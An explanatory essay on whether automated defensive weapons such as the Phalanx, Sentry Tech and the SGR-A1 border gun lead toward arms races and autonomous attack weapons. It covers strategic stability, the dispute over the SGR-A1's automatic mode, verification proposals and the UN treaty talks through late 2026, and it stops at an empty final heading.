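# Whether automated defensive weapons such as sentry guns lead to arms races and catastrophic technologies

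## Sentry guns, strategic stability and the escalation claim

A sentry gun is a weapon on a fixed or vehicle mount that uses sensors to detect, track and aim at targets, usually to guard a ship, a border or a base. Some models require a person to approve each engagement, while others can fire without approval. Navies first used such guns against missiles and aircraft; since the 2000s, armies have also pointed them at people. Some writers hold that even this modest automation helps start a process that could end in arms races, accidental wars and technologies capable of mass killing. Others think that the process stops early, or that automated defence makes war less likely.

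### How a sentry gun works

An automated gun first uses cameras, heat sensors or radar to detect that something has appeared or moved in its sector. Software then classifies the object by comparing its shape, heat or speed with stored patterns. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes how the SGR-A1, a South Korean border gun, uses a low-light camera and pattern-recognition software to distinguish people from animals and other objects. Classification is easier for a ship's gun because few harmless things fly straight at a warship at great speed.

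Once the software has classified a target, the system tracks it by repeatedly measuring its position, keeping the gun pointed at it, and working out its speed and direction. It also predicts where the target will be, since bullets take time to arrive. If a target crosses the line of fire at speed *v* and the bullet takes *t* seconds to get there, the gun must aim *v* × *t* ahead. With a flight time of one second, the lead is 5 metres for a person running at 5 metres a second and 300 metres for an object crossing at 300 metres a second.

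People disagree most about the approval step, which comes before the gun fires. Under human authorisation, the system alerts an operator and does not fire until that person approves. Under human supervision, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Military writers call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

The reason for letting a weapon fire without waiting for human approval is that an attack may leave too little time to wait. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 3 kilometres in ten seconds. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue for a ban on autonomous weapons but acknowledge that missiles and mortar shells can leave people too little time to react. Someone walking towards a border post leaves much more time. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*,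 puts the reach of the SGR-A1's machine gun at 800 metres, which takes nearly ten minutes to walk. His case for letting such a gun fire by itself therefore rests on harder situations: waves of attackers, simultaneous intrusions at several places, or a sniper who will be gone a moment later. Operators struggle to control several guns at once, and waiting for approval in those situations could cause the defenders to lose their line.

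### Ships, Gaza and the Korean border

The oldest family of working sentry guns defends ships. Phalanx, made by the American company Raytheon, scans the sky and the water for incoming objects and shoots at missiles and aircraft at short range. According to TribLive's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*, the US Navy had it on 145 ships in 2013, and the gun could fire 4,500 rounds a minute. Armies have since adopted similar guns on land. A recent example is Ukraine's Sky Sentinel, an anti-drone turret that appeared in May 2025.

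In 2007 Israel's military deployed Sentry Tech, a sentry gun system for use against people, along the fence around Gaza. Its small armoured posts stand some hundreds of metres apart, each with a heavy machine gun under a protective dome. One soldier operates the weapon from a remote station, using information from cameras, ground sensors, radar, aircraft and drones. The system can find a target and keep the gun trained on it, but a person has to give the order to fire. It covers a strip nearly 1,500 metres deep. Israeli sources have said that approving a killing is complex but can take less than two minutes. They also say that soldiers use the guns mainly for warning shots, and that merely opening the dome often makes people turn back. Even with human authorisation required, operators have shot dozens of people with Sentry Tech. The first reported death was in December 2008, during an Israeli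 offensive in Gaza.

South Korea's SGR-A1 guards the Demilitarized Zone, the 250-kilometre strip that separates the country from North Korea. The government began funding the gun in 2003. Samsung Techwin, then Samsung's defence subsidiary, led the work with Korea University, and they had prototypes by 2006. Velez-Green describes three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can spot a target two miles away by day and one mile away at night. The gun can speak a warning and recognise surrender, for example when a person drops a weapon and raises both hands. Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat every human in the zone as an enemy. Velez-Green argues that soldiers can reasonably presume anyone within the gun's range to be a combatant, because the zone is so heavily fortified and most refugees from the North travel through China instead. On this argument, the software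 only has to distinguish people from animals, which would not be enough on an ordinary border, where the same presumption could not be made. Velez-Green also writes that the zone contains no civilians, but the South Korean farming village of Daeseong-dong lies inside it, so the presumption can hold only on stretches that the villagers do not enter.

In June 2010 the South Korean army installed one unit at a guard post in the central part of the zone, at a reported cost of 400 million won, or about $330,000. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) said that the unit was armed with a machine gun and an automatic grenade launcher, and that the army would install the robots at guard posts along the whole zone if the trial succeeded. It is unclear how many the army later deployed, because the project is secret.

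### The dispute over the SGR-A1

Whether this gun can kill without approval has been in dispute since its early days. Toby Walsh, an artificial-intelligence researcher, wrote in The Conversation in 2015 that it has an automatic mode in which it will identify and kill people up to four kilometres away without human intervention, unless they unambiguously raise their hands. The distance is almost certainly wrong. TribLive reported that the sensors could detect an intruder at four kilometres, which is five times the range Velez-Green gives for the gun itself.

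Other sources agree with Walsh, though, that the mode exists. Velez-Green cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the *International Review of the Red Cross*, several large news organisations and a report that California Polytechnic State University prepared for the US Office of Naval Research. The university's researchers wrote in 2008 that a soldier could fire the gun, or the robot could fire it itself in a fully automatic mode.

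Samsung Techwin has denied this repeatedly. In 2007 *Popular Science* reported that the company insisted a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures", although they can carry out surveillance automatically. TribLive repeated the company's position in 2013 that a human in a remote bunker must decide to shoot. Velez-Green counters these denials with a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, that a human and not the robot *should* make the ultimate decision about shooting. He takes "should" to imply that the robot could make that decision. This is thin evidence, because an engineer explaining a safeguard he had built in might well use the same word.

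The South Korean government has been less forthcoming than the manufacturer. *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* reports that a defence ministry spokesman confirmed on 13 July 2010 that the military had been testing such robots, but declined to give details. Press accounts of the trial described remote control. In one article, an operator in a command centre gives the order to fire after failing to identify an intruder over the robot's audio and video link. The Slashdot contributor shikaisi quoted this article at the time in *South Korea Deploys Killer Robot In DMZ*. The procedure it describes requires human authorisation, but the standard for firing is rather permissive.

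Velez-Green concludes that outsiders can't be sure whether the robot has an automatic mode, and adds that neither Samsung nor the government could risk admitting to one after the bad publicity the robot had brought them. That motive is plausible and makes their denials less informative, but it isn't evidence that the denials are false. Accounts of the 2010 trial point to a human who gave the order, but it is still unclear whether the software also had an automatic setting. Experts consulted by TribLive thought an operator could alter the robot to make lethal decisions on its own. Another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, can be set to fire automatically or to require human confirmation, and it looks the same from the outside either way. DoDAAM, the company that unveiled it in December 2010, says all its customers have configured it to require confirmation.

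### Automatic and autonomous weapons

Writers on military automation use "autonomous" in more than one sense, so whether a sentry gun counts depends on the definition. A 2012 US Defense Department directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A supervised gun still meets this definition, because the supervisor can intervene but doesn't have to. Under a literal reading, the definition also includes Phalanx.

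Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, quotes the same definition but lists a mobile platform among the weapon's core elements, along with sensors, processors and the algorithms that start an attack. A gun bolted to a guard post has no such platform. Klare accepts that Phalanx can fire autonomously, but he distinguishes it from other autonomous weapons because it cannot go out and search for targets and because operators are always present to take over.

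Altmann and Sauer prefer to distinguish automatic from autonomous systems. Automatic defences, in their account, stand still or sit on ships and trailers. They fire at objects, not people, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits in fairly orderly surroundings. Autonomous systems would operate without human control or supervision in open and changing surroundings, against many kinds of target including individual people, for a long time after activation, and might learn as they went. The two tests sort the guns differently:

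| Gun and setting | Targets | Who decides to fire | Under the 2012 US definition | Under Altmann and Sauer's distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, firing by itself | Missiles, aircraft | The system, with people able to take over | Autonomous | Automatic |
| Sentry Tech | People | A soldier | Not autonomous | Neither; a person controls it |
| SGR-A1, as Samsung describes it | People | A soldier | Not autonomous | Neither; a person controls it |
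| SGR-A1, as Walsh describes it | People | The system | Autonomous | Between the two |

The gun in the last row is hard to classify because it would have the fixed post, limited set of actions and controlled surroundings of an automatic defence, but would target people. Altmann and Sauer admit that many systems fall in this grey area. They write that autonomy increases by degrees and that some advanced automatic systems already aim at the source of incoming fire. Such a system attacks whoever launched a shell rather than just stopping the shell, which blurs the line between defence and offence as well as the line between automatic and autonomous.

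### The two parts of strategic stability

The larger fears about these weapons concern strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to build up arms against each other or to strike first in a crisis. The idea comes from Cold War nuclear planning. Altmann and Sauer take their definitions from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study for the US Congress that followed President Reagan's 1983 call for a defence against nuclear missiles.

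Arms-race stability concerns how a planned deployment affects the scope and pace of military competition. A deployment is destabilising if the other side is likely to respond and that response is likely to prompt a still larger deployment by the first side. The underlying problem is the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe.

Crisis stability concerns the temptation to use weapons once a confrontation has begun. The Office of Technology Assessment counted a weapon as destabilising if it would add significant incentives to start a nuclear attack, above all to start one quickly, before leaders could gather reliable information and weigh their options. It reasoned that a leader in a crisis compares the likely results of striking first and striking second, and considers how likely war is anyway. If the two results hardly differ, the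 leader has little to gain from haste. Missile submarines that can survive an attack are therefore stabilising, since they preserve second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Large numbers of accurate missiles that could destroy the other side's retaliatory forces are destabilising.

This logic also applies to defences. The office imagined two rivals whose defences could save either most of their land-based missiles or a large part of their cities, but not both. Each might then think it had a chance of surviving only if it attacked first and used its defences against a weakened reply. Defences that could protect only the retaliatory weapons would have a calming effect by comparison. A defensive weapon's effect on stability therefore depends on what it protects and whose retaliation it would weaken. A machine gun with a range of 800 metres does not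 weaken any country's nuclear retaliation, so conclusions about missile defence may not apply to border guns.

Altmann and Sauer extend the vocabulary of strategic stability to conventional weapons in general. Their definition of crisis instability includes any slide from peace into war and any rise to a higher level of violence within a war. They also stress that arms races and crisis instability reinforce each other. Competition in arms produced missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which made crises more dangerous, and fear of a first strike encouraged the development of nuclear submarines.

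The strategist Colin Gray, who sat on the study's advisory panel, disagreed with these definitions. He wanted "stability" to include a plausible prospect that the West could defeat its enemy and survive. The office observed that this concept rules out mutual deterrence, but it acknowledged that an unstable arms competition need not be bad for the country that starts it. A race in pure defences, for instance, might wind down once both sides felt well protected.

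### The escalation claim as a chain

With these terms in hand, the claim that sentry guns lead towards catastrophe comes apart into seven links.

1. Defence turns into attack. Engineers move the sensing and aiming techniques of fixed guns into mobile weapons that go looking for targets. Altmann and Sauer record the common view that automatic defences are precursors of autonomous weapons, and they emphasise that autonomy is mostly a matter of software, which is easy to copy.
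2. Rivals respond. When a leading state deploys such weapons, others find it comparatively easy to follow, and each deployment invites another.
3. Fast systems clash. The weapons of two hostile forces react to each other in a fraction of a second, and a false sign of attack, such as sunlight that software mistakes for a rocket flame, starts real fighting. This would be inadvertent escalation, a rise in violence that no government intended. The Office of Technology Assessment saw the danger for automated missile defence in 1985, though it also thought that automation might help, by forcing planners to work out their responses in advance.
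4. Force becomes easier to use. Leaders who risk machines instead of soldiers pay a lower political price for attacking. Velez-Green argues the reverse for fixed sentries, which in his view raise the price of an invasion and so deter it.
5. Nuclear deterrence weakens. A swarm is a group of many drones that coordinate with one another and need few or no human controllers. Klare worries that swarms able to hunt missile submarines and mobile launchers could push a government to fire its missiles before it lost them.
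6. People misuse related technologies. Cheap components and copied software reach terrorist groups, or neighbouring fields of research yield new means of killing, among them the military nanotechnology on which Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote in 2004.
7. AI development grows less careful. States that fear falling behind field systems before they understand their limits, and the same haste spreads to the development of AI at large. Walsh argued in The Conversation that an AI arms race would end in disaster for humanity.

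Each link in the escalation claim needs its own evidence. The history of weapons procurement can show whether techniques have passed from ship guns to attack drones, but not whether two swarms would misread each other. War games and accident records are relevant to that second question, but they cannot establish that a president who has robots will order more attacks.

A sequence of links can be unlikely even when each link is likely, because their probabilities multiply. A claim that needs several links is at most as probable as the least probable one, and less probable than that unless the others are certain. If, for illustration, each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, three in a row have about a 51 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and all seven have about a 21 per cent chance.

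Not every version of the claim needs all seven links. Terrorists could misuse armed drones without any arms race between states, and swarms could threaten submarines even if leaders remained just as reluctant to go to war. If several separate routes could lead to disaster, the chance that at least one does is higher than the chance for any single route, which raises the estimate again. The fair procedure is to count only the links that a particular argument needs.

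Most writers who describe these dangers have weapons other than sentry guns in mind. Altmann and Sauer draw their examples chiefly from fast combat drones and swarms, and they concede that the escalation they describe between automatic forces would not occur if only one side had them. Walsh wrote that he and the other signatories of a 2015 open letter against a military AI arms race wanted to ban only offensive autonomous weapons and had "nothing against defensive weapons", including Phalanx. Anyone who argues that a gun at a border fence leads to the same dangers must also show either that it leads to mobile attack weapons or that rivals arm themselves against the gun itself.

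## From fixed defence to attack weapon

To turn a fixed sentry gun into a mobile attack weapon, engineers and commanders would have to change what it fires at, where it can go, how long it runs unattended and how much a person still decides. They could make these changes separately, and some are far cheaper than others.

### What would have to change

A ship's gun can pick out a missile by its speed and direction. Vehicles are harder to identify. A tank has a distinctive shape and gives off heat, but its crew may hide it under a net, and a lorry carrying soldiers looks much like a civilian one. People are the hardest targets, because the laws of war protect civilians, the wounded and anyone who surrenders, and a camera often can't show whether someone is protected. Moving from missiles to vehicles to people mostly requires new software, plus the images and trials needed to make it reliable.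 The SGR-A1's software would be of little use in a town because it treats everyone in its zone as an enemy.

Making the weapon mobile takes new hardware and software. A gun bolted to a guard post has steady power, a fixed position and an unchanging view. On a vehicle, it needs an engine, a navigation system, a mount that holds its aim over rough ground, and software that can find targets against unfamiliar scenery. Weight severely limits airborne weapons. Altmann and Sauer expect the smallest drones to carry a few hundred grams at most. Mobility does not by itself make a weapon offensive, though. Ukraine's vehicle-mounted Sky Sentinel still shoots down drones that approach it, and some tanks carry launchers that automatically shoot down incoming rockets.

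How long a weapon runs depends on its fuel and batteries, and on how much commanders are willing to leave to a machine. Phalanx may stand ready for hours, but it fires for seconds at a time with its crew on board. A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that circles over an area until a target appears and then dives onto it. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists one Israeli model, the Mini Harpy, with a range of 100 kilometres and a flight time of two hours. A target can stop being military in that time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying civilians.

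Distance and time also create more opportunities for error. A gun that reaches 800 metres and covers a half-circle watches about one square kilometre (½ × π × 0.8²), while a circle with a radius of 100 kilometres covers about 31,400 square kilometres (π × 100²). No drone could search all of that in two hours, but it could pass over far more people and vehicles than ever come near a guard post in a closed zone. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the number of harmless encounters multiplied by the chance of a mistake in each. If that chance is one in a thousand, 20 encounters at a guard post would lead to an average of 0.02 wrongful attacks, and 2,000 encounters by a drone would lead to two. These figures are only illustrative, but the difference in encounters is why an army might accept an error rate at a guard post and reject the same rate on a drone.

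Changing the human's role may require no new parts. Altmann and Sauer write that autonomy could come down to "little more than a checkbox" on a screen, and the Super aEgis II already has such a setting. The effort goes into testing and doctrine. Officers have to decide when a crew may select the automatic setting, how to stop the weapon and who answers for a mistake. Armies also have an incentive to keep a person in the firing sequence because, as Altmann and Sauer point out, autonomous weapons might kill their own troops faster than anyone could step in.

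Turning a sentry gun into an attack weapon therefore requires new hardware only for mobility and endurance, which armed drones already have. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer thought it was already feasible to make a remotely controlled combat drone fire by itself at targets matching a simple pattern. An army that wanted an autonomous attack weapon would probably add software to a drone rather than adapt a sentry gun.

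### The case for a slippery slope

PAX makes the best-documented case that the steps nevertheless follow one another. Slijper asked 50 arms producers about their policies on autonomy and ranked them by whether they worked on relevant technology and whether they had explained how people would stay in control. He rated 30 companies as a high concern, 16 as a medium concern and four as best practice. The products he lists include loitering munitions from a dozen companies and border guns from DoDAAM, Rafael (Sentry Tech) and Hanwha, which acquired the SGR-A1 when it took over Samsung Techwin.

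According to Slijper, weapons are becoming more autonomous, operating with less remote control, in larger numbers, over wider areas and for longer periods. He considers loitering munitions most at risk of operating without meaningful human control. One is the Turkish Kargu, which can fly in a group of 30 and whose maker was adding facial recognition. Global Issues' *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines* (2019), an article in which PAX presented the same survey, adds the Brimstone missile, which can search an assigned area for targets of a set type. PAX conceded that people still controlled these weapons, but held that "we are already well on our way down a very slippery slope". The Clingendael Spectator, a Dutch foreign-affairs magazine, described the worry as a gradual reduction in the human role.

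The survey is better evidence of a trend than of its cause, because it lists both border guns and loitering munitions but does not show that one led to the other. Its ranking also partly measures how willing companies were to reply to a peace group, since a company that worked on relevant technology and did not give a meaningful answer went into the highest category. Some of the examples are less autonomous than they sound. The Kargu's maker boasted that it could attack by itself once someone had entered the target's coordinates, which means a person still chose the target.

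People who speak of a slippery slope may mean that shared parts make the next weapon cheaper to build, that handing one decision to a machine sets a precedent for handing over the next, or that there is no clear place to stop. These claims need different evidence, and some are better supported than others.

### Shared parts and the record of Phalanx

The argument from shared parts is that an army that has paid for sensors, tracking software and target recognition can build the next weapon for less, and so is more likely to build it. Some companies do make both defensive and attack weapons. Rafael makes Sentry Tech and a loitering munition, and Slijper lists Raytheon as working on ship and air defences as well as drones and swarm technology. Engineers at these companies could share what they know, although the list does not show that they have.

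The parts that sentry guns share with attack weapons make attack weapons easier to build, and they have also become much cheaper. Altmann and Sauer report that lidar, the laser sensor that gives a self-driving car a view of its surroundings, fell from five-figure prices to a few hundred dollars. They also count ten countries developing armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001. But most of the shared parts did not come from sentry guns. The car industry drove down the price of lidar, and commercial drone makers did much the same for small aircraft, so an autonomous drone would probably cost about as much as it does now if no army had ever bought a sentry gun.

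Phalanx provides the longest test. The US Navy installed the first production guns on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea in 1980, and more than twenty other navies have used the weapon since. A later version added an infrared camera so that sailors could fire at small boats and helicopters. From 2005 the US military used a trailer-mounted version in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. SeaRAM, another Raytheon product, carries guided missiles in place of the gun. Phalanx's targets have widened from missiles to boats with people in them, and the gun has been used on land, but it has not become a weapon that goes out to find an enemy.

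The Phalanx gun has served as a last-ditch defence and, as one would expect, has sometimes failed. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. In 1991 the gun on another frigate, the Jarrett, fired at decoy material launched by the battleship Missouri, and some of the rounds struck the Missouri. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri used Phalanx in an exercise and shot down an American aircraft that was towing the practice target. The gun worked as intended in January 2024, when the US destroyer Gravely used it to shoot down a missile at very short range in the Red Sea. Navies kept using Phalanx throughout, but neither its failures nor its successes led them to use it to seek out targets.

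Autonomous attack weapons developed from other weapons, some of them older. In 1943 both Germany and the United States used torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a vessel. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for radar stations and dives onto them, appeared around 1990 and has more in common with anti-radar missiles than with any gun. If the escalation claim requires automated attack to have grown out of earlier automated defence, it mostly doesn't fit this history, in which automated attack came first or developed in parallel.

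The record of Phalanx shows that automated defence can stay defensive for more than four decades, but it is weaker evidence about guns that target people. Phalanx finds its targets with a radar that looks for fast objects, which is no help in finding a soldier, so there was never much an attack weapon could reuse. Border guns that recognise people with cameras are much closer to a drone that hunts people, but they are only about twenty years old, few countries have them, and South Korea keeps its project secret.

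### Precedent

The argument from precedent is about permission rather than technology. Once a government has let a machine fire at missiles, officials may find it harder to explain why a machine should not fire at aircraft, then vehicles, then people.

How far a precedent extends depends on the reasons given for it. Navies let Phalanx fire by itself because a missile leaves only seconds to respond and has nobody on board. Neither reason applies to a person walking towards a fence. But supporters can extend the argument from speed, as Velez-Green did in his case for automatic border guns. US deputy defence secretary Bob Work extended it further in 2016, when he said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move faster than human reactions, such as in cyber or electronic warfare. Altmann and Sauer report that he then added that a competitor more willing to trust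 machines might force the country to reconsider. On that reasoning, the limit depends on how fast the enemy's weapons are, and each side can use the other's automation to justify its own.

There is also evidence that governments can delegate one decision to a machine and refuse to delegate the next. DoDAAM says that its customers all chose to require human confirmation for a gun that can operate without it. The ICRC accepts that autonomous weapons may attack missiles and warships but wants to ban those that target people, and it has been able to maintain that distinction. A precedent therefore doesn't force anyone to take the next step, but it gives people who want to take it an argument, which is strongest when they can cite a rival's speed as the reason.

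The ICRC also warns that if states develop weapons that fire at people by themselves, police and other security forces may use them too, although human rights law allows such forces to use lethal force only as a last resort. It expects armed groups and criminals to get hold of them as well. This warning applies more directly to sentry guns than most of the strategic arguments do, because guarding a border is closer to police work than defending a ship is, and the people who approach a border fence in peacetime are often not soldiers.

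### Whether there is a place to stop

Altmann and Sauer observe that autonomy increases gradually. This supports the third version of the slope, in which no clear boundary separates acceptable systems from unacceptable ones because each small improvement looks much like the last.

A boundary can be worth drawing even if it is not sharp. Rule-makers need one that is clear enough to apply and placed where it does some good. Countries set a voting age, for example, even though people become adults gradually. Researchers already sort these weapons for their own purposes. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), has separate tables for air defences, robotic sentry weapons and active protection systems, the launchers that protect tanks from rockets.

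The ICRC proposes fairly clear limits. It would ban any system triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. It would allow the remaining systems to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would exclude objects such as buses and bridges, which become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, and may stop being military objectives before the weapon strikes.

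That line does not separate defence from attack, however. It would rule out a fixed border gun that fires at people by itself, but permit a drone that flies over enemy territory and destroys tanks, provided that its users met the other limits. The ICRC drew the line to protect people from unlawful attack, and by that standard the gun may well be the worse weapon. Someone whose main fear is an arms race between great powers would worry much more about the drone, which the line could still permit.

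### Exempting defensive weapons

Several prominent campaigners against autonomous weapons have tried to draw the line between offence and defence instead. The 2015 open letter proposed banning offensive autonomous weapons, such as armed quadcopters that search for people. Walsh, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre would allow most defences against missiles and robots. This exemption is practical because navies would not give up Phalanx for a treaty, and a ban that included it would lose support from countries whose signatures matter most.

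Critics object that "defensive" describes how someone uses a weapon more than what the weapon is. Sentry Tech stands on the Israeli side of a fence but can shoot well beyond it. A gun that fires back at the source of a shell is still attacking. An army can also move its automatic defences forward to protect an advance. These examples are persuasive against relying on the word "defensive" alone. They are less of a problem for the exemption if it covers only guns that shoot at incoming uncrewed objects, because moving such a gun doesn't change what it shoots at.

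The United States already has a rule with an exemption much like this. Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy that is the source of the common definition of an autonomous weapon, requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it bans no weapons. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they do not select people as targets. Phalanx therefore does not need approval, but an American version of the SGR-A1 that fired at people by itself would.

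The physicist Mark Gubrud has argued that the directive permits the weapons it seems to restrain. The review can approve them, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it in an emergency. He has also criticised the category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are exempt from the review. This category includes missiles that find their target only after launch, provided that an operator has chosen the target or group of targets and that procedures make it likely that the missile will encounter nothing else. In Gubrud's view, a missile that searches for a ship, identifies it among several objects and attacks it has selected its own target, even if it is classed as semi-autonomous.

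Gubrud is right that the directive works as a licensing system, but it is less obvious that it is also a slippery slope. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, officials extended the exemption from the defence of crewed platforms to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. After eleven years, however, the exemption still excluded weapons that target people. A later government could rewrite the directive without anyone else's approval, which is one reason other countries want a treaty.

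### Checking compliance

Inspectors can count missiles and measure silos, but they can't see from the outside whether a gun needs human approval to fire, because the difference may lie only in its software. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state would let foreigners read its weapons' software. Even if one did, its engineers could change the program back within minutes of the inspectors' departure.

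States could still write a rule. Altmann and Sauer point to a 1995 agreement that bans blinding laser weapons but no other lasers. It prohibits a practice rather than a technology, and the same approach would leave ordinary robotics and AI unrestricted. The difficulty is finding out whether someone has broken the rule.

For that they propose a "glass box", somewhat like an aircraft's flight recorder. Every relevant weapon would carry a device that securely stores the sensor data and all signals between the weapon and its operators. Nobody outside the country would normally see the records. If another treaty member suspected an illegal attack, it could ask for the records of that attack, and the accused state would give them in encrypted form to an international monitoring body. Investigators could then see what the operator saw, when the operator gave the order and whether the weapon had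 fired before it.

An accused state would have a strong motive to alter the file before handing it over. Altmann and Sauer suggest that tamper-resistant databases such as blockchain could help. These rely on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. If the weapon sent the hash of each record to the monitoring body straight after an attack, the state could keep the record secret but could not replace it unnoticed, because the monitors could recalculate the hash from the file they received and compare it with the original.

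Some weaknesses remain even with perfect records. A state could build weapons without the device and deny owning them, or claim that the recorder was lost in battle. Someone has to suspect a violation before anyone asks for the data, and victims often can't tell whether a person ordered the attack. A log may also show that an operator pressed a button without showing that the operator had the time or information to make a real decision, so an operator who approved forty targets in a minute would appear to have followed the rules.

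A fixed gun is the easiest weapon to check in this way because it survives its own attack, stays where inspectors can find it, and can send its data by cable to a safe place. A loitering munition destroys its recorder when it hits the target, so the data is lost unless the munition has already sent it by radio. But autonomy is attractive partly because it lets a weapon keep radio silence. The glass box would therefore work best on guard guns and worst on the mobile weapons that Altmann and Sauer most want to control.

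### Where the treaty talks stand

Most of the negotiation takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that its members extend by adding protocols on particular arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on elements of a possible agreement.

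The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person sets the type of target in advance. Phalanx fits it in its automatic setting, and so would an SGR-A1 that fired by itself. The draft has no exemption for defence, although one clause allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". In a speech that the Dutch government published as Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, In den Bosch had earlier listed whether to include existing defensive systems among the controversial points.

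The experts' draft instead advised states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out by itself, to keep it within a defined perimeter, and to use it only against "military objects". These limits closely match the changes that would turn a guard gun into an attack weapon. A fixed gun meets the limits on area and perimeter because it can't move. The draft prohibited only weapons and uses that break the existing laws of war.

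By July 2026 the draft no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked states to restore that restriction and add a ban on targeting people. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, the chair was still circulating suggestions about the definition on 31 August, the day the final session opened. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

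Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the final report of the talks. The report kept a definition, the need for human judgement and control, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the laws of war. It no longer refers to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The loss of traceability matters for verification because a glass box makes a weapon's actions traceable. The status of defensive systems also remained unresolved. Türkiye said in another United Nations transcript that it regards the definition as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

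The proposals and rules treat three sample weapons quite differently:

| Proposal or rule | Phalanx firing at missiles | Border gun firing at people by itself | Drone hunting tanks by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015 | Permitted | Depends on whether it counts as offensive | Banned |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Permitted without senior review if supervised | Needs senior review | Needs senior review, unless it counts as semi-autonomous |
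| Experts' draft, December 2025 | Permitted if it can comply with the laws of war | The same, though "military objects" may not include people | Permitted if it can comply, with advice to limit area and time |
| ICRC's additions, August 2026 | Permitted within limits | Banned | Permitted within limits |

Support for a treaty has grown much faster than agreement on its contents. In 2017 Altmann and Sauer counted 19 governments in favour of a ban, and two years later Slijper counted 29. By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. These counts are not fully comparable, because a state can want binding rules without wanting a ban.

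The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has voted by wide margins for action on autonomous weapons. Its first two resolutions on the subject passed by 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions in December 2023 and by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions a year later, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The 2024 resolution acknowledges the risks of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. It attributes these risks to autonomous weapon systems in general and does not distinguish guard guns from attack drones. The Assembly also voted 167 to 5 for further exchanges on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

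In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, went further and called for negotiations on an instrument. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 countries voted in favour, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Such resolutions are not binding, and three of the five opponents are among the leading developers of autonomous weapons.

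The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it open negotiations on a rulebook, but the effort fell short, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The parties instead gave the expert group a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and repeated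 its call for a ban on systems that directly target humans.

The conference did not decide what to do about defensive weapons. Its Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, expects the next two years to help determine which autonomous weapons states should ban and which they should regulate, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Until the experts report in 2028, no treaty specific to autonomous weapons limits a border gun that fires by itself. Each government decides whether to switch on the automatic setting, based on its own policy and its reading of the laws of war.

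## How defensive guns can feed an arms race

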